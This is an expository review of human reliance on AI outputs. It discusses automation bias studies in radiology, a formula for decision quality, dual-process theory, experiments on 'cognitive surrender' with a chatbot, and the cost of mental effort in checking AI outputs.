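# Whether requiring deliberate reasoning improves human decisions about accepting AI outputs under pressure

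## What a good decision about an AI output is

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. The answer may be a diagnosis, a prediction that a borrower will default, a hiring recommendation or a block of code. The person accepts the output by acting on it as given and rejects it by doing anything else, including changing it. Policymakers often want a person to make the final decision so that someone can catch the system's mistakes, but people miss many of them. One proposed remedy is to make people reason explicitly before they accept an output. Judging such a remedy requires a measure of how good the resulting decisions are, and an experiment with radiologists is a useful place to start looking for one.

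### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported on 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. They assigned each image a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The screen also showed a suggested category. The radiologists believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

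The eleven inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion and 19.8% of those that came with a wrong one. For the eleven moderately experienced readers, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. The five very experienced readers had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. They did better than the other groups when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

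In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that twelve errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The experiment also had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, so some of the gap could come from the images themselves. The researchers acknowledged the missing comparison, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. A later experiment included one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without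 AI. So wrong outputs do change novices' minds. It is less clear how much experience protects people, because the two experiments disagree and both had only a few senior readers.

Readers in the mammography study also rejected correct suggestions, an error that gets less attention than accepting wrong ones. In all three groups, readers correctly rated only about 80% of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. Accepting those suggestions would have given the correct rating, so readers must have rejected about a fifth of them. Weighting each group's accuracy by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and about 71% for the very experienced. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%, so the inexperienced readers would have scored higher by doing that, even though they accepted wrong suggestions more readily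 than the other groups.

### The four outcomes, and automation bias

An output is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The two desirable outcomes are accepting a right output and rejecting a wrong one. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It is one possible cause of overreliance, which is a count of the cases in which people accept wrong outputs. A radiologist who studies an image closely and is still misled by a wrong suggestion has overrelied without showing automation bias. The bias can also occur without causing a mistake, as when a radiologist accepts a correct suggestion without looking at the image.

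Published work often treats agreeing with an AI's wrong answer as proof of over-relying on it. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated systems. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This method doesn't separate residents who deferred to the AI from those who would have made the same mistake alone. People also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which identical wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

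A researcher needs to know what a person thought before seeing the AI's advice to tell whether they deferred to it or already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone began with the right answer, received wrong advice and switched. It draws no conclusion about reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 recent experiments and found that 20 collected the data this scheme needs by asking participants for an initial answer before showing them the AI's.

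That procedure makes people decide first, which is itself one of the requirements under test, so much of what researchers know about how people accept AI outputs comes from people who had already gone through a version of the proposed safeguard. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the simpler four outcomes, partly because many real decisions involve no independent first answer and partly because a first answer may anchor the second.

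### Why the share of rejected outputs is a poor measure

Even if the worry is that people accept too many AI outputs, a rise in rejections doesn't show that a safeguard works, because accuracy depends on which outputs people reject. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes ten decisions, each between two options, with an AI that is right on seven. The person accepts seven outputs and rejects three. If the three rejected outputs are the wrong ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the three rejected outputs are right, the person has also accepted the three wrong ones, and only four final decisions are right. Someone who rejected three of the ten at random would get 58% of decisions right on average.

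The random case, in which people cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, matters most for judging a safeguard. In a two-option task, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of outputs they accept, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. A requirement that only makes them more suspicious will therefore lower their accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, rejecting another ten percentage points of outputs at random lowers expected accuracy by eight points. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that people always do worse than the AI alone, however skilled they are, if the share of outputs they accept is below twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, that minimum is 80%, so a person who rejects more than a fifth of its outputs cannot beat it.

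The same reasoning applies to measures that increase acceptance. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran a pilot with 121 lay participants who decided on loan applications with AI advice. Some participants also saw the predicted financial result of each option. Those participants tended to follow the AI more often, especially when it was wrong, so their ability to tell good advice from bad seemed to decline.

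### A formula for decision quality

Decision quality is how good the final decisions are over all cases, whether the AI is right or wrong. Five quantities determine it. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of right outputs that people accept, and w the share of wrong outputs they accept. Let h be a person's chance of ending up right after rejecting a right output, and g the same chance after rejecting a wrong one.

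| Outcome | Share of all cases | Chance that the final decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right output, accepted | a × r | 1 |
| Right output, rejected (underreliance) | a × (1 − r) | h |
| Wrong output, accepted (overreliance) | (1 − a) × w | 0 |
| Wrong output, rejected | (1 − a) × (1 − w) | g |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives decision quality:

Q = a[r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − a)(1 − w)g

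In a choice between two options, rejecting a right output always produces an error, so h is 0, and rejecting a wrong one always corrects it, so g is 1. The formula then reduces to the one Schoeffer and colleagues use. Most work allows more than two options. An editor who rewrites a sound paragraph may well produce another sound one, which puts h above 0. A radiologist who rejects a wrong BI-RADS category may pick a different wrong one, which puts g below 1.

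Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, h is 0.7 and g is 0.5, and people accept 95% of its right outputs (r) and 60% of its wrong ones (w). Decision quality, Q, is then 0.9065, slightly better than the AI alone. If people are then required to reason before accepting, and w falls to 40%, Q rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.010. But people who look harder for faults also find some that are not there. If r falls to 90% as a result, Q drops by 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0135, which leaves it at 0.9030, lower than before the requirement. In a thousand decisions, the requirement prevents 10 errors and causes 13.5 on average. An evaluator could still mistake it for a success by measuring only overreliance, which falls by a third, or only rejections, which rise from 8.5% to 15% of outputs.

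The loss is larger than the gain because right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones. In general, a requirement improves decision quality only if the fall in w, multiplied by (1 − a)g, exceeds the fall in r, multiplied by a(1 − h). With the numbers above, w has to fall by more than 5.4 points for every point that r falls. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, the threshold would be 1.4 points. In a two-option task with the 90% system, it is 9. The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a requirement to improve decisions, unless it barely reduces the acceptance of right outputs. The possible gain is also limited, since a requirement that eliminated overreliance would raise quality by only 0.03 in the example.

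Q gives all errors equal weight, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary further examination. Leaving time aside, the requirement in the example would be worth having if an error it prevented did more than 1.35 times the harm of an error it caused. Anyone who defends a requirement because the stakes are high should therefore say which kind of error does more harm.

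Experiments have found this trade-off. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI in the role of devil's advocate consistently reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, whether its performance was high or low. An AI that recommended an answer had the opposite effect. But when the AI performed poorly, a version that supplied analysis without a direct recommendation reduced both errors. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance, so the literature is better able to detect when a safeguard reduces overreliance than when it increases underreliance.

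Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a more basic objection, which is that accepting a wrong output is not always the person's fault. Someone who knows that a system is right nine times in ten, and has no better information about the case at hand, does best to accept. One acceptance in ten will then count as overreliance even though the person reasoned well. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's. They divide the person's shortfall from this ideal into two parts. One comes from accepting too often or too seldom overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from choosing badly which outputs to accept, at a given rate of acceptance.

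A requirement to reason that lowers r and w by the same amount only makes people accept fewer outputs. In the worked example, lowering both by ten points would reduce quality by 0.022. To improve quality in that example, the requirement has to widen the gap between r and w, which means people must get better at telling which outputs are wrong.

### The case for requiring people to reason

The proposed requirements come in four kinds:

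- Deciding first: the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's and may then revise it.
- Reflecting on a prompt: the person stops to consider a question, for instance what would count against the output.
- Writing a reason: the person puts into words why they accept or reject the output, as a medical ethicist whom Sánchez cites recommends that clinicians do, on grounds other than the fact that the system produced it.
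- Answering to someone: the person expects to have to defend the decision, and Dratsch told RSNA that a sense of accountability can help to decrease automation bias.

Designers use the term cognitive forcing for a step at the moment of decision that is meant to interrupt quick, intuitive judgement and start slower, step-by-step reasoning, a contrast that psychologists treat under the name of dual-process theory. Deciding first is one form of it. Behind all four kinds lies roughly the same argument, which has four premises:

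1. People under pressure often accept AI outputs without checking them.
2. A requirement to reason makes them check.
3. Checking separates wrong outputs from right ones.
4. The errors that this prevents outweigh the right outputs that people reject as a result and the time that they spend.

If all four hold, the requirement improves decisions under pressure. If any of them doesn't hold, the argument fails, though the requirement might still help for some other reason.

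Pressure can mean a time limit, a heavy workload or high stakes, and there is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect. Readers in the mammography experiment got faster over the session, but practice alone could explain that, so the experiment does not settle whether any of these pressures makes people accept AI outputs without checking them. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier work in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on the AI and sometimes decreased it, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began.

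Whether a requirement makes people check depends on why they weren't checking. Guo and colleagues distinguish people who lack information, such as how accurate the system is, from people who have the information but lack the motivation to process it. They suggest that accuracy figures might help the first group and cognitive forcing might help the second. People can also satisfy a requirement without checking. A clinician can accept a suggestion at a glance and then write a plausible reason for it, and some will, because checking takes effort.

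Even honest checking may not reveal which outputs are wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this depends on whether the task lets a person verify an answer more easily than find one. If an AI draws a path through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that weighed most, people can't use the list to confirm the prediction. In the studies of AI explanations that Fok and Weld tabulate, the only clear cases where explanations helped people and AI together do better than either alone were those where the explanation let people verify the answer. They think that most tasks do not allow easy verification. They write about explanations, not requirements to reason, but the same problem applies, because a person who can't test an output can reflect on it for a long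 time without learning whether it is right. Missing knowledge is also an obstacle. According to Sánchez, it contributes to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and being told to think again does not supply it.

The last premise concerns time, which Q leaves out. If a requirement adds half a minute to each decision, it adds more than eight hours over a thousand outputs. If people kept accepting right outputs exactly as before, the requirement in the worked example would prevent ten errors over those thousand outputs, at about fifty minutes of extra work per error. That time is worth spending to prevent a missed cancer but not a misfiled invoice. Under a fixed deadline, the extra time per decision also usually leaves less time for the other cases in the queue.

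## Fast and slow thinking when people accept or reject advice

The case for requiring people to reason assumes that they otherwise wouldn't and that reasoning leads them to better answers. Both ideas come from dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous, with fast thinking labeled System 1 and slow thinking System 2. Some later experiments suggest that reconsidering an answer corrects fewer mistakes than the popular version of the theory implies.

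### What separates the two kinds of thinking

The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who had each developed a version of the theory, restated it in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). In their account, fast thinking is autonomous, meaning that once triggered, it runs to completion without attention. It uses little working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while working with it. Slow thinking depends on working memory and lets people reason about things they don't believe, as when a doctor asks what else she would expect to see if the suggested diagnosis were wrong. Evans and Stanovich use the term cognitive decoupling for keeping such suppositions separate from actual beliefs.

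The other familiar contrasts only tend to accompany these. Fast thinking is usually quick, unconscious and associative, while slow thinking is usually conscious and follows rules. Evans and Stanovich warn in particular against assuming that fast thinking causes all errors and slow thinking produces correct answers. For example, a doctor can spend ten minutes building a case for a diagnosis she settled on in the first second.

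On their account, fast thinking supplies a default answer, and slow thinking may then intervene, but people often accept the default after a cursory check or none at all. Slow thinking is more likely to intervene when something feels wrong, when the person has time and motivation, or when someone tells them to think again. Cognitive forcing is meant to prompt this intervention.

The standard illustration is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three short puzzles that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05. Average scores ranged from 2.18 out of three at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to 0.57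 at the University of Toledo.

A person who answers ten cents to the bat-and-ball problem may have failed to check the answer, or may have been unable to find a better one. *What does the CRT measure?* (Levy, 2022) describes an experiment that separated these failures by leaving the tempting answer out of the four options. Participants still chose wrongly on 27% of trials, although the researchers had told them to deliberate and assured them that one option was correct. They took longer than usual, but those who took longest were no more accurate. Requiring deliberation can help people who didn't check their answer, but it does little for those who can't do the arithmetic.

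An AI output gives a person a second possible default answer, alongside their own first thought. If the two differ, the conflict may prompt slow thinking, but if they match, nothing seems wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose between AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. The most dangerous wrong outputs may therefore be those that match the mistakes a hurried person would have made alone.

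### How often second thoughts correct the first

Dual-process theory has many critics. David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018) argue that the features usually attributed to each type of thinking do not reliably occur together. Evans and Stanovich's narrower definition answers much of this objection because it doesn't require those features to occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer (2011) go further, arguing that intuitive and deliberate judgements rest on the same principles. The most important objection to consider when requiring people to reason, however, concerns whether right answers come from intuition or deliberation.

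Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the theory by asking people for two answers to the same problem. *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic* (Jarrett, 2016) describes their four experiments, which involved hundreds of participants. In one problem, a sample contains 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and a person drawn from it is strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but a technician is far more likely because the sample contains so many more of them. Other problems asked whether a conclusion followed logically from its premises.

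Participants first had to answer quickly, within three seconds in one experiment. In another, they also had to memorise a grid pattern, which occupied the working memory that slow thinking needs. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked before giving a final answer.

About half the time, people gave a wrong first answer and kept it. They were right at once about 30% of the time, and they corrected a wrong first answer only about 10% of the time. On these rounded figures, roughly three quarters of the correct final answers had been correct from the start, and people corrected only about one in six of their wrong first answers.

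Some participants may have engaged in slow thinking before the deadline, or some of the quick correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Guessing can't explain all of them, because people answered differently when the stereotype and the numbers favored the same answer. Bago and De Neys propose a hybrid model in which fast thinking produces several competing intuitions, some logical and some based on stereotypes. When one intuition is much stronger than the others, people are confident and rarely reconsider. When two are about equally strong, people are less confident, think for longer and change their answers more often. Participants' confidence ratings partly supported this.

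Participants were free to reconsider but not required to, so the low rate of correction doesn't show that requiring them to reason would fail. A requirement might prompt a second look from people whose wrong intuition was so strong that they felt no need for one. But it would also make everyone whose first answer was right go over the problem again, which takes time and could lead some of them to abandon that answer.

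### When a quick judgement deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. Their joint article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), gives two conditions for trusting fast thinking. The environment must be regular enough that the cues people notice predict what will happen, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, since people can feel sure of an intuition when neither does.

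A clinician who uses an AI makes two judgements, and the conditions may hold for only one of them. The first is about the patient. Tumours look regular enough on mammograms for radiologists to learn to recognise them, but feedback is uneven. A biopsy soon tests a suspected cancer, while a missed cancer may be found years later, perhaps at another hospital.

The second judgement is whether this particular AI output is right. A radiologist can develop an intuition for that only if the system's errors have recognisable signs. Experience will help if the system tends to mistake scar tissue for tumours, for example, but not if its wrong outputs look like its right ones. A software update can also change the errors and make earlier experience misleading. Radiologists also get feedback only on cases that someone later investigates, so they can't learn from errors in the rest.

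Long experience with images therefore doesn't guarantee skill at judging AI outputs. This may be why wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. These readers knew mammograms well but had never used the simulated system.

The two conditions also suggest where slow thinking could help. If the system's errors have recognisable signs but the clinician has had little feedback, she can still use explicit knowledge, such as a published list of the system's weaknesses. If the errors have no recognisable signs, she can only check the output against other evidence. If her intuition is well trained, having to give reasons could make her distrust a sound judgement that she can't easily explain.

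### How intuition leads people to override an AI

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they decided whether to follow an AI. The two tasks were predicting people's incomes and classifying biographies. The AI explained its predictions either by giving a weight to each piece of information that had contributed to the prediction or by showing two similar cases, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

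Chen and colleagues use the word intuition broadly, for any belief or rule of thumb that people bring from their knowledge and experience, including ones they apply slowly. They observed three ways in which such intuitions led people to override the AI:

- A participant felt strongly that the answer was something else.
- A participant had a view about which facts mattered, and the explanation showed the AI relying on the wrong ones.
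- A participant knew of a general limitation of AI systems and inferred that this prediction was unreliable.

Explanations that listed weights did not improve decisions compared with having no AI, and led people to follow wrong predictions. Explanations based on similar cases reduced overreliance, and people and AI together did better with them than either did alone. Chen and colleagues think the similar cases fitted better with how people form intuitions. Participants could draw their own conclusions from the cases, which could also signal that a prediction was unreliable.

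The second and third routes involve reasoning, but the reasoning starts from something the person already believes. Someone who has no idea what determines a salary will find little to object to in an explanation, however carefully they read it.

The comparison of the explanations was exploratory, and almost three quarters of the participants had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud may also have made participants more attentive than usual. Earlier work that they cite, which used a different kind of example, found that examples helped people less than weights did. The study is more useful for showing how people come to reject an output than for estimating how often they do.

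### Shaw and Nave's experiments on "cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School, reports a larger set of experiments on how people solve CRT puzzles when they can ask an AI for the answer. Shaw and Nave introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where a person hands part of a task to a tool but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. They also propose that psychologists treat AI as a "System 3" alongside the two kinds of human thinking.

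All three experiments used seven puzzles with open-ended answers. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside the puzzles, and participants could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short rationale.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they did not consult it.

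Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it. If Bago and De Neys are right that doubt leads people to reconsider, this added confidence removes one trigger for slow thinking.

The second experiment, with 485 people, limited about half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. The third, with 450 people, offered about half of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. In both experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, placed at random, which served as the comparison without AI. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The second experiment's figures with the chatbot cover only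 the people who used it at least twice, so its effect looks larger than it would across all participants.

| Condition | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second, 30-second limit | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

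Shaw and Nave expected the 30-second time limit to make people rely on the chatbot more, but people with the limit consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without it. Both groups followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). People with the limit followed its right answers less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%), but this drop was not significantly larger than the drop for wrong answers. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Typing a question also uses up part of the 30 seconds, whereas in many workplaces the output is already on the screen.

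The time limit had a clearer effect on people who tried to correct the chatbot. Across all three experiments, people who consulted it and got a wrong answer adopted that answer 73.2% of the time, replaced it with the right one 19.7% of the time and replaced it with another wrong one 7.1% of the time. Under the time limit, successful corrections fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, and failed ones rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. So in most of the lost corrections, people still rejected the wrong answer but didn't find the right one. In the formula for decision quality, the limit mainly reduced g, the chance of being right after rejecting a wrong output, and had much less effect on w, the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

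Incentives and feedback brought the largest improvement. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share of its wrong answers that they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of its right answers that they followed rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap between r, the share of right outputs accepted, and w, the share of wrong outputs accepted, widened from about 8 points to about 35. A requirement to reason would have to produce this kind of change to improve decisions with an accurate AI.

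Designers can draw only limited conclusions from this result. Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so nobody can tell which mattered. Few workplaces can tell people right after each decision whether it was correct. Accuracy also rose by about 22 points when people solved puzzles without the chatbot, so the treatment made them better at the puzzles in general. They may have caught more of the chatbot's errors mostly because they were working harder at everything.

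In the pooled analysis of 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts, the chatbot's accuracy had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more. It had a smaller effect on people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and on people with a higher need for cognition (a stable tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it, so part of their advantage may come from consulting it less often.

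### Missing deliberation or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave interpret following the chatbot's wrong answers as a failure to deliberate, but they did not observe deliberation directly. They counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot, received a wrong answer and gave that answer. Someone who had already wrongly concluded that the ball costs ten cents, and then got the same answer from the chatbot, would count as having surrendered.

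Many people who followed the chatbot's wrong answers may have given the same answers without it, because these were the answers that the puzzles tempt people to give. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of such puzzles. Yet their accuracy was only about 14 points below that of people without the chatbot. If people who consulted it and then overrode it did as well as they would have done alone, only about a third of the adopted wrong answers replaced a right answer, and the rest replaced answers that would probably have been wrong anyway. Asking people to answer before they saw the chatbot's answer would have settled this, but it would also have changed the behaviour under study.

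The participants may also have been reasonable to trust the chatbot. They had no warning that it would give confident wrong answers to half of the puzzles, and people who use such systems for simple arithmetic have good grounds to expect correct answers. With the chatbot's right and wrong answers weighted equally, people who had access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. Copying every answer would have given them about 50%.

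The balance shifts further with a more accurate assistant. If the chatbot were right nine times in ten and people behaved exactly as they did in the first experiment, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, while someone who copied every answer would solve 90%. Most of the gap would come from right answers that people never asked for or did not use. The 67% is only an illustration, because people would probably consult a better assistant more often. But it shows why a high rate of following wrong answers is weak evidence that people follow advice too often.

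Shaw and Nave reply to the idea that this trust is reasonable. If people follow the chatbot because they think it is accurate, feedback that reveals its errors should make them follow it less. In the third experiment the habit did weaken, but it did not disappear. This test is limited because participants had only six puzzles with the chatbot, about three of which came with wrong answers, and they consulted it on only some of them. If someone had previously seen AI give nine right answers out of ten, then saw two more right answers and two wrong ones, its record would be eleven out of fourteen, or 79%. That is still well above the accuracy of the average participant working alone, so continuing to accept its answers would be sensible.

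Levy makes a philosophical version of the same defence, though he wrote before these experiments and about people taking the CRT without AI. People learn much of what they know from others, and he argues that deferring to a source that is likely to know better is rational even when it leads to a false belief, just as a detective can reason well from misleading evidence and accuse the wrong person. He suggests that the wording of the puzzles works like an implicit recommendation of the tempting answer, and that some people who do badly are more willing to accept such recommendations. If he is right, an explicit answer from a chatbot gives them an even better reason to defer.

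The most plausible explanation for the results on these puzzles is that people had good reason to trust the chatbot at first, but many also skipped a quick check. A participant can check the bat-and-ball answer in a few seconds by adding the two prices, which is less work than solving the problem from scratch. Incentives and feedback improved performance, including on the puzzle without the chatbot, which indicates that many people could have done better with more effort. People with more fluid intelligence also rejected more of the wrong answers, which suggests that some of the errors were detectable.

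Published comment on the preprint has mostly concerned whether surrender is bad. The disagreement is less about the data than about the word "surrender", which makes all deference sound like defeat. In the blog essay *Surrendering to AI*, Pires objects to commentators who concluded from the experiments that people should not surrender to AI. Shaw and Nave concede much of this, calling surrender "not inherently irrational" and saying that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. Wharton Executive Education (2026) also describes deference as potentially rational in well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate than people.

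*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes a decision from the earlier decision about how to make it, and deliberation can happen at either point. Following an AI is a form of delegation, and people often choose such strategies in advance so that they don't have to think hard about every case. A doctor might study a system's record carefully, decide to rely on it for routine scans, and then accept its outputs at a glance. An observer who saw only that last step would see no reasoning. Requiring her to reason about each scan would make her repeat work she had already done, unless the scan differed from those she had in mind.

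The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, and lists three possible causes: people trust the AI, having an answer available makes committing to one seem easier, or fluent wording suppresses the feeling that something needs checking. The AI in that work was almost always wrong, and whether advice from a mostly reliable AI has the same effect remains untested. A chatbot's humanlike manner could also contribute to surrender, but Shaw and Nave did not test this, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

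Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack information about a system need a different remedy from people who lack the motivation to check it. Researchers could begin to separate these two problems by telling some participants the assistant's true accuracy and paying others for correct answers without giving them feedback. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw advised people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer before they turn to the AI, and then use the AI to challenge or refine that answer. His experiments did not test this advice, since participants could open the chatbot before they had thought about the puzzle.

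## Why stating reasons takes effort

Suppose a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department feeling ill and tired. An AI system reads his vital signs and gives him a triage score of 4, on a scale from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait longest). The hospital requires the nurse to give a reason before she accepts the score. This requirement combines three tasks.

The nurse has to check the score against the evidence. She asks the patient about chest pain and reads his list of medicines. It includes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so his normal pulse is less reassuring than it looks.

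She also has to hold the pulse, the drug and the man's age in working memory, because they matter in combination, while she asks what each would mean if the score were wrong. If a colleague interrupts her, she may lose track of her reasoning even though she has seen every fact.

Finally, she has to put her judgement into words. She may have noticed that the man looks grey and sits unusually still, and she may recognise this from earlier patients who turned out to be very ill. But people often recognise a pattern without being able to name the cues, so finding the words takes extra work.

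A nurse can do one of these tasks without the others. She could check thoroughly but write only "looks unwell". She could also read only the AI's summary and write "vital signs within normal range", which is true and sounds like a reason.

### Mental effort as a cost

*Is it cognitive effort you measure?* describes a demand-selection task that Wouter Kool and colleagues used in 2010 to measure how strongly people avoid mental work. Participants see digits and judge either whether a number is odd or even or how large it is. They repeatedly choose between two options, one of which is harder because it makes them switch between the judgements more often. Nobody tells them about the difference or rewards them for choosing either option.

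In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people did a version of this task and chose the easier option 65% of the time. They were right on 95% of the easier trials and 93% of the harder ones, so a wish to avoid mistakes might explain some of the preference. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain it, since people with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more.

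Effort discounting measures the same reluctance in money. The experimenter offers a fixed sum for a hard task and a smaller sum for an easy one, then adjusts the smaller sum until the person finds the two offers equally attractive. Someone who finds $1.40 for the easy task as attractive as $2.00 for the hard one will give up 60 cents to avoid the extra effort. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) used this method in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* and found that the amount people gave up depended on the difficulty of the task, the money at stake, their age and how much they usually engage in thinking.

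Some people don't mind the effort. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easy task overall, but some sometimes chose the difficult one, especially when it offered a larger reward. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* accounted for differences in skill and found that people had little preference between two similar levels of demand. People with a high need for cognition tend to prefer heavier loads, as the title of *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* states.

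These laboratory tasks have little at stake, and a nurse has better reasons to make an effort than someone sorting digits. The results support the claim that most people prefer to avoid effort, but they don't show how strong that preference is compared with concern for a patient's safety. People probably also resist some of the three tasks in the triage example more than others. According to *Wagers for work*, people resist a task more when it makes heavy demands on working memory and cognitive control, though researchers don't yet know which of those demands people most want to avoid.

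### When checking is worth the effort

If effort is a cost, it makes sense to check an AI output only when the expected benefit is larger:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking would correct the error, L is the loss that a correction avoids, and c is the burden of checking, in the same units as L.

Let d be 0.4 and L be 100. If the nurse thinks one score in twenty is wrong, p is 0.05 and the expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2. If she thinks one in five is wrong, the benefit is 8. If checking takes effort equivalent to 5 units of benefit, she should accept the score in the first case and check it in the second. She should check when p exceeds 0.125.

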